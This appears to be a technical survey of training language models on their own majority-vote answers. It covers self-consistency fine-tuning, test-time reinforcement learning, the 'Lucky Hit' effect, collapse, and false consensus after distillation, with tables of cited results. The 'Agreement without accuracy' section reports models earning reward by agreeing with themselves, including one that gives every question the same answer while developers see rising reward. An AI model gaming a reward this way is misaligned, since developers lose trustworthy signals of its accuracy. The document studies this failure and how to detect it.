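Gorbett and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by looking for contradictions. They pair claims so that exactly one in each pair is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, which can be proved without an answer key. The frequency of such cases is therefore a lower bound on the rate of shared errors.

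Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check detects six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their answers are consistent and look the same as two correct verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues prove that further analysis of the unlabelled answers cannot reveal these errors without an assumption about which claims are true.

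After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check proved 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the test. On three of the tests, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false, and the check could prove 2 to 11 percent false. The check requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, so a badly written pair can produce a false alarm.

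Consistent models pass the check even when they are wrong. A program could turn an answer to the problem about Henry's bicycle ride into the claims "The distance is 40 miles" and "The distance is not 40 miles". Two models that both leave out the final stretch will wrongly label the first claim true and the second false, so the check will miss the error.

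## Training on majority answers

Majority voting requires many traces for every question and leaves the model unchanged. Developers can instead train the model to reach the majority answer in a single trace. They sample many traces on questions without an answer key and treat the most common answer to each question as correct. Then they either train the model to imitate the traces that reach this answer or reward those traces in reinforcement learning. The labels are right only where the majority is right, and the training changes the model that generates the traces for later votes.

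### One training round

On the problem about Janet's ducks, four of ten traces gave the correct answer, 18, and the other six gave five different wrong answers. Suppose that on the problem about Henry's bicycle ride, six traces give 40 and four give the correct answer, 25. The program labels the first problem 18 and the second 40, so it rewards the four correct traces on the first and the six wrong traces on the second.

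He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how such rewards change the answers. If a majority answer has probability p and training continues on one fixed set of rewards until it settles, the new probability is

p′ = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and grows as the training lets the model move further from its earlier version. Real updates go only part of the way. With k = 2, the formula gives these results, in percent.

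| Rounds | Ducks: traces giving 18 (right) | Bicycle: traces giving 40 (wrong) | Bicycle: traces giving 25 (right) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 57 | 75 | 25 | 41 |
| 2 | 73 | 86 | 14 | 44 |
| 3 | 84 | 92 | 8 | 46 |
| Without limit | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

In the limit, one trace gives the answer that a very large vote gave before training, so average accuracy reaches the same 50 percent. Agreement rises to 100 percent on both problems, so it no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. He and colleagues prove this convergence assuming that the majority answer never changes. In a real model, training on one question also affects the others, so a model that learns to read problems better elsewhere could still change its bicycle answer to 25.

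### Fine-tuning on majority traces

In the 2022 paper that introduced self-consistency, Wang and colleagues suggested using votes to produce training data. Later that year, Huang, Gu and colleagues tried this on PaLM-540B in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They sampled 32 traces from the model for each training question and kept every trace that reached the most common answer. They stored each one in four formats, with and without worked examples in the prompt and with and without the reasoning in the output, to keep the model from becoming tied to one style.

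This filter removes traces but keeps every question. A question on which only six traces agree still gets a label, but it supplies 24 training examples, compared with 128 for a unanimous question, so uncertain labels have less influence on training. This helped on the GSM8K training questions because wrong majority answers usually had few supporting traces. It does not help when many traces agree on a wrong answer.

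After training, voting accuracy rose from 74.4 to 82.1 percent on GSM8K, from 78.2 to 83.0 on DROP (reading questions that often need arithmetic), and from 90.0 to 94.4 on the school-science test OpenBookQA. A single trace from the trained model was about as accurate as a vote had been before training, and sometimes more accurate. The model also improved on tests it had not trained on, such as AQuA and StrategyQA.

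### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced imitation with rewards and trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question the model writes 64 traces, and the program finds the most common answer y. The reward for a trace with answer a is

R(a, y) = 1 if a = y, and 0 otherwise

The program then trains on 32 of the traces using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each trace's reward with its group's average. It samples again from the updated model, so the labels can change from round to round, whereas Huang and colleagues fixed theirs before training began.

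The table shows the accuracy of a single trace, in percent, before and after training. Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each test. AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
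| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

When Zuo and colleagues trained models on majority answers, the gains were large in mathematics and small on GPQA, where wrong answers match each other more often. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which had already been trained for long reasoning, rose from 51.7 to 69.2 percent on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as it did when trained on the correct answers.

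The trained models also became more accurate than the votes that had supervised them. On AMC, a single trace from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was over 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote among 16 traces. This could not happen with the fixed labels in the worked example. Zuo and colleagues attribute it to repeated sampling, since a better model produces better labels. Training on one test also raised accuracy on the others, so the model had not merely memorised its own answers.

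### Why wrong labels did not prevent the gains

On AIME 2024, only 37 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first majority labels were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "Lucky Hit". Suppose two of ten traces on a question share a wrong answer, one is correct, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The majority label is wrong, so the two traces that match it wrongly get a reward and the correct trace wrongly gets 0. The other seven correctly get 0, so 70 percent of the rewards are right.

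This figure overstates the quality of the training signal. The model was right in only about 13 percent of its AIME samples, so giving every trace a reward of 0 would also be correct about 87 percent of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it. When a question's label is wrong, every trace that earns a reward is wrong.

Other evidence suggests that some of the improvement did not depend on the labels. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems chosen because nearly all of their majority answers were wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the labels matched the official answers, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC improved.

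Training on wrong labels can still teach a model to end its response. Base models, which developers have not yet tuned to follow instructions, gained the most. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 2,339 tokens per response on the easiest MATH-500 problems, with a limit of 3,072, probably because it kept writing after it had answered. It was also right less often on these problems than on those of middle difficulty. After training, it averaged 624 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 percent.

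Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested the instruction-tuned version of the same model. It scored 73.2 percent on MATH-500 before any test-time training, the level the base model reached after it. Training with majority rewards raised the tuned version to 77.9 percent. Most of the base model's 40-point gain on MATH-500 therefore seems to be what ordinary instruction tuning provides. The pattern differs on AIME 2024, where the tuned version also gained eight points, from 11.1 to 19.1 percent, although that is only two or three problems.

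### Agreement without accuracy

Longer training reverses the gains. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems and compared majority rewards with rewards from the answer key. The two runs performed equally well at first. Then the majority reward kept rising while that model's accuracy fell, because it was earning rewards for agreeing with itself. Adjusting the temperature, number of samples and other settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

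Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, counted the different final answers in each training batch. The number shrank until the model gave the same final answer to every question. A model that always answers 7 earns the full reward because its sampled answers always agree, even though they no longer depend on the question.

Training on majority answers can also do milder damage, reducing the number of problems a model ever solves without any visible collapse. Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested it with 16 samples per problem. The share of correct samples barely changed, from 6.9 percent before training to 6.7 percent after. But before training the model solved seven problems at least once, and afterwards it solved two in every sample and the other 28 in none, so no later vote or selection method could recover the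 five it had lost. On AMC, Qwen2.5-7B's single-trace accuracy rose from 22.4 to 40.7 percent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 63.9 to 55.4 percent.

Drawing more samples did not improve one version of Ye and colleagues' method. With either eight or 64 traces per question, it averaged 34.4 percent over a set of benchmarks, but training with 64 took five times as long.

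### When majority labels succeed

The starting accuracy a model needs depends on the test. The table gives results from the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, who scored every model at the end of a fixed training budget, not at its best point during training. The last column shows results for their own, more cautious training method. Figures are percentages before and after training.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | AMC, majority rewards | MMLU-Pro mathematics, majority rewards | MMLU-Pro mathematics, cautious method |
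|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.0 → 33.6 | 39.5 → 10.9 | 39.5 → 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.5 → 29.9 | 43.5 → collapsed | 43.5 → 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.3 → 44.8 | 53.6 → 46.0 | 53.6 → 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 46.8 → 53.7 | 55.2 → 65.9 | 55.2 → 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 → 52.7 | 72.4 → 76.1 | 72.4 → 77.2 |

On MMLU-Pro, majority rewards helped the two models that started above 55 percent accuracy and harmed the three that started below it. On AMC they helped every model, including one that started at 18.5 percent. This fits the mode condition, since wrong answers coincide more often on multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU-Pro. Across five models and six tests, majority rewards raised accuracy in 23 cases, lowered it in four and led to collapse in three. Two of the collapses were on AIME 2025, where the models started at 0.3 and 0.8 percent.

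The size of the training set is another possible explanation, because the MMLU-Pro subset has 1,351 questions and the AMC set has 83. He et al. varied the size while keeping the number of training steps at 600. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more it ended with rewards rising and accuracy falling. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, while a large one shifts its behaviour on everything. All five models in the table improved on MATH-500, which has 500 questions, so no sharp limit holds for every model.

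The cautious method pairs a trace that reaches the chosen answer with one that doesn't, and trains the model to prefer the first. Where agreement is low, it gives more weight to pairs the model already ranks in that order, which makes the update smaller. It also stores traces from questions that were once unanimous and returns to them if the majority later changes. The method limits the damage from accidental majorities, but it cannot correct a wrong answer with strong support, and it collapsed on AIME 2025 with the same two models.

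Ye and colleagues also reward a trace according to how common its answer is, but they exclude the answer's own tokens from the update, so that only the reasoning is trained. This makes it harder for the model to raise its reward by simply learning to output the common answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 29.5 percent before training, 41.4 with majority rewards, 43.3 with this change, and 43.9 with rewards based on the correct answers. The majority-reward figure is inflated, because Ye and colleagues used a validation set with known answers to pick the best version of the model before it collapsed.

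### Filters, second opinions and outside checks

A stricter filter labels a question only when the leading answer has strong support. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses such a filter and, on other questions, trains the model away from unlikely answers instead of towards a doubtful majority. This protects against weak majorities, but errors with high agreement still pass the filter, as they would pass any threshold set below the certifying level.

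*Dual Consensus* (2026) adds a second model and scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its vote shares from the two models, 2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁). Suppose the wrong answer has 60 percent of the first model's votes and 10 percent of the second's, and the correct answer has 30 percent of each. Pooling the votes would favour the wrong answer, by 35 percent to 30. The harmonic mean favours the correct one, by 30 percent to 17, because it is low when either model gives an answer few votes. The second model helps only where the two models do not share the error. In experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base, pooling the votes gave 64.7 percent accuracy on MATH, against 78.7 percent with the first model's votes alone.

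Outside checks can break the loop because they don't depend on the model's existing beliefs. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes tool-verified answers in the vote, so a popular wrong answer can lose. He et al. tested a related idea on Countdown, a puzzle where the player reaches a target number by arithmetic. The model judged its own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent without the usual collapse.

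### Consensus training that lowers accuracy

Khanbayov and Kurban found that training on consensus made a chart-reading model worse in all five runs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 250 questions about five types of chart, using the model's most common answer across eight drawings of each chart as the label. They tested it on those types and on 100 questions about two others, pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The first three runs use the same charts with different random seeds.

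| Run | Trained types, one drawing | Trained types, vote among eight | New types, one drawing | New types, vote among eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.8 | −6.4 | −18.8 | −27.2 |
| 2 | +0.6 | −4.4 | −10.5 | −18.8 |
| 3 | +1.0 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −10.4 |
| 4 | −11.4 | −21.2 | −12.8 | −24.0 |
| 5 | −5.1 | −10.4 | −12.1 | −18.5 |

Agreement on the new chart types rose in every run as accuracy fell. On the trained types, which supplied the labels, the AUROC of agreement fell in every run, by 0.014 to 0.124, so agreement became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. It became a slightly better guide on the new types.

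The results contradict those of Kaya and colleagues, who used a similar recipe on natural images and reported gains on nine benchmarks. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the difference to how errors are distributed. Their model often misread a chart the same way in every style, and training then reinforced the misreading. Before training, it was right on only 20 to 32 percent of single drawings of scatter plots, and in two runs this fell to between 0 and 6 percent. But the experiments also differ in models, tasks and how they combine answers, and some of the loss on new chart types may come from fine-tuning on so few questions. The loss is consistent for one model and one chart generator, but its size varies too much to predict.

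### False consensus after distillation

Training can create agreement on wrong answers even when its labels are right. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. In *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, Jukić and Titov (2026) used the same model as teacher and student. The teacher saw a solution whose answer had passed a check, while the student saw only the problem, so the student learned to be as confident as a model that had read the solution.

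Standard distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 61.4 to 84.1 percent on new problems from its training source, but lowered it from 51.9 to 43.8 percent on four other mathematics tests. Jukić and Titov drew 16 samples per problem on those four tests and counted cases of false consensus, in which at least 75 percent of the samples gave the same wrong answer. Among problems with a wrong majority answer, false consensus was more common with standard distillation than with any other method they compared.

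It also reversed the relationship between agreement and accuracy. As the agreement rate rose above 60 percent, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 53 to 43 percent. Jukić and Titov's own method reduces the teacher's influence over tokens to which the student assigns low probability, and limits how far the student can drift. With that method, majority accuracy rose from 60 to 89 percent over the same range. A user who chose an agreement threshold before distillation would therefore need to test it again afterwards.

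### Synthesised traces as training data

CRAFT, which builds one trace from the steps that several share, produces short, orderly solutions that look like good training material. Ling and colleagues' quality measures do not show whether a model would learn better from such traces. Also, more than two in five of the traces that CRAFT built with GPT-5.4-nano on Omni-MATH ended in a wrong answer, and a reader without an answer key could not tell which ones from their tidy presentation.

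A trace can reach the right answer through a false step. Huang and colleagues' filter keeps such traces because it selects by final answer, and a model that learns to imitate them is trained on the false step as well.

Training a model to imitate solutions with correct answers can still lower its accuracy on other problems. Jukić and Titov fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own solutions after removing those with wrong answers. Its accuracy rose from 61.4 to 80.8 percent on problems from the same source but fell from 51.9 to 39.4 percent on other mathematics tests. Reinforcement learning with the answer key raised accuracy just as much on problems from the same source, and the model scored 53.6 percent on the other tests. When two other models imitated their own solutions, their accuracy on the other tests fell by four to five points. CRAFT's traces might work better because they leave out detours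 and unsupported steps, but a developer would have to test this on problems from a new source.

### Labels for questions that people cannot check

Majority labels are most attractive where no answer key exists, such as for research problems beyond the knowledge of the model's supervisors. They require only computation and can be right more often than a single trace. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that they provide "no independent guarantee of correctness". If most traces rest on the same false assumption, training rewards that assumption, and the model may stop producing traces that question it.

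The developer may not notice a collapse, because agreement and reward both rise during it. Counting the different answers a model gives across questions is one check that needs no answer key, and it would have caught the model that gave every question the same answer. It would miss a model that confidently gives each question a different wrong answer. To catch that, the developer needs to test the model throughout training on questions of the same kind that are kept out of training and have answers from another source. For questions that nobody can answer, the nearest substitute is easier questions, but accuracy on those may not carry over.
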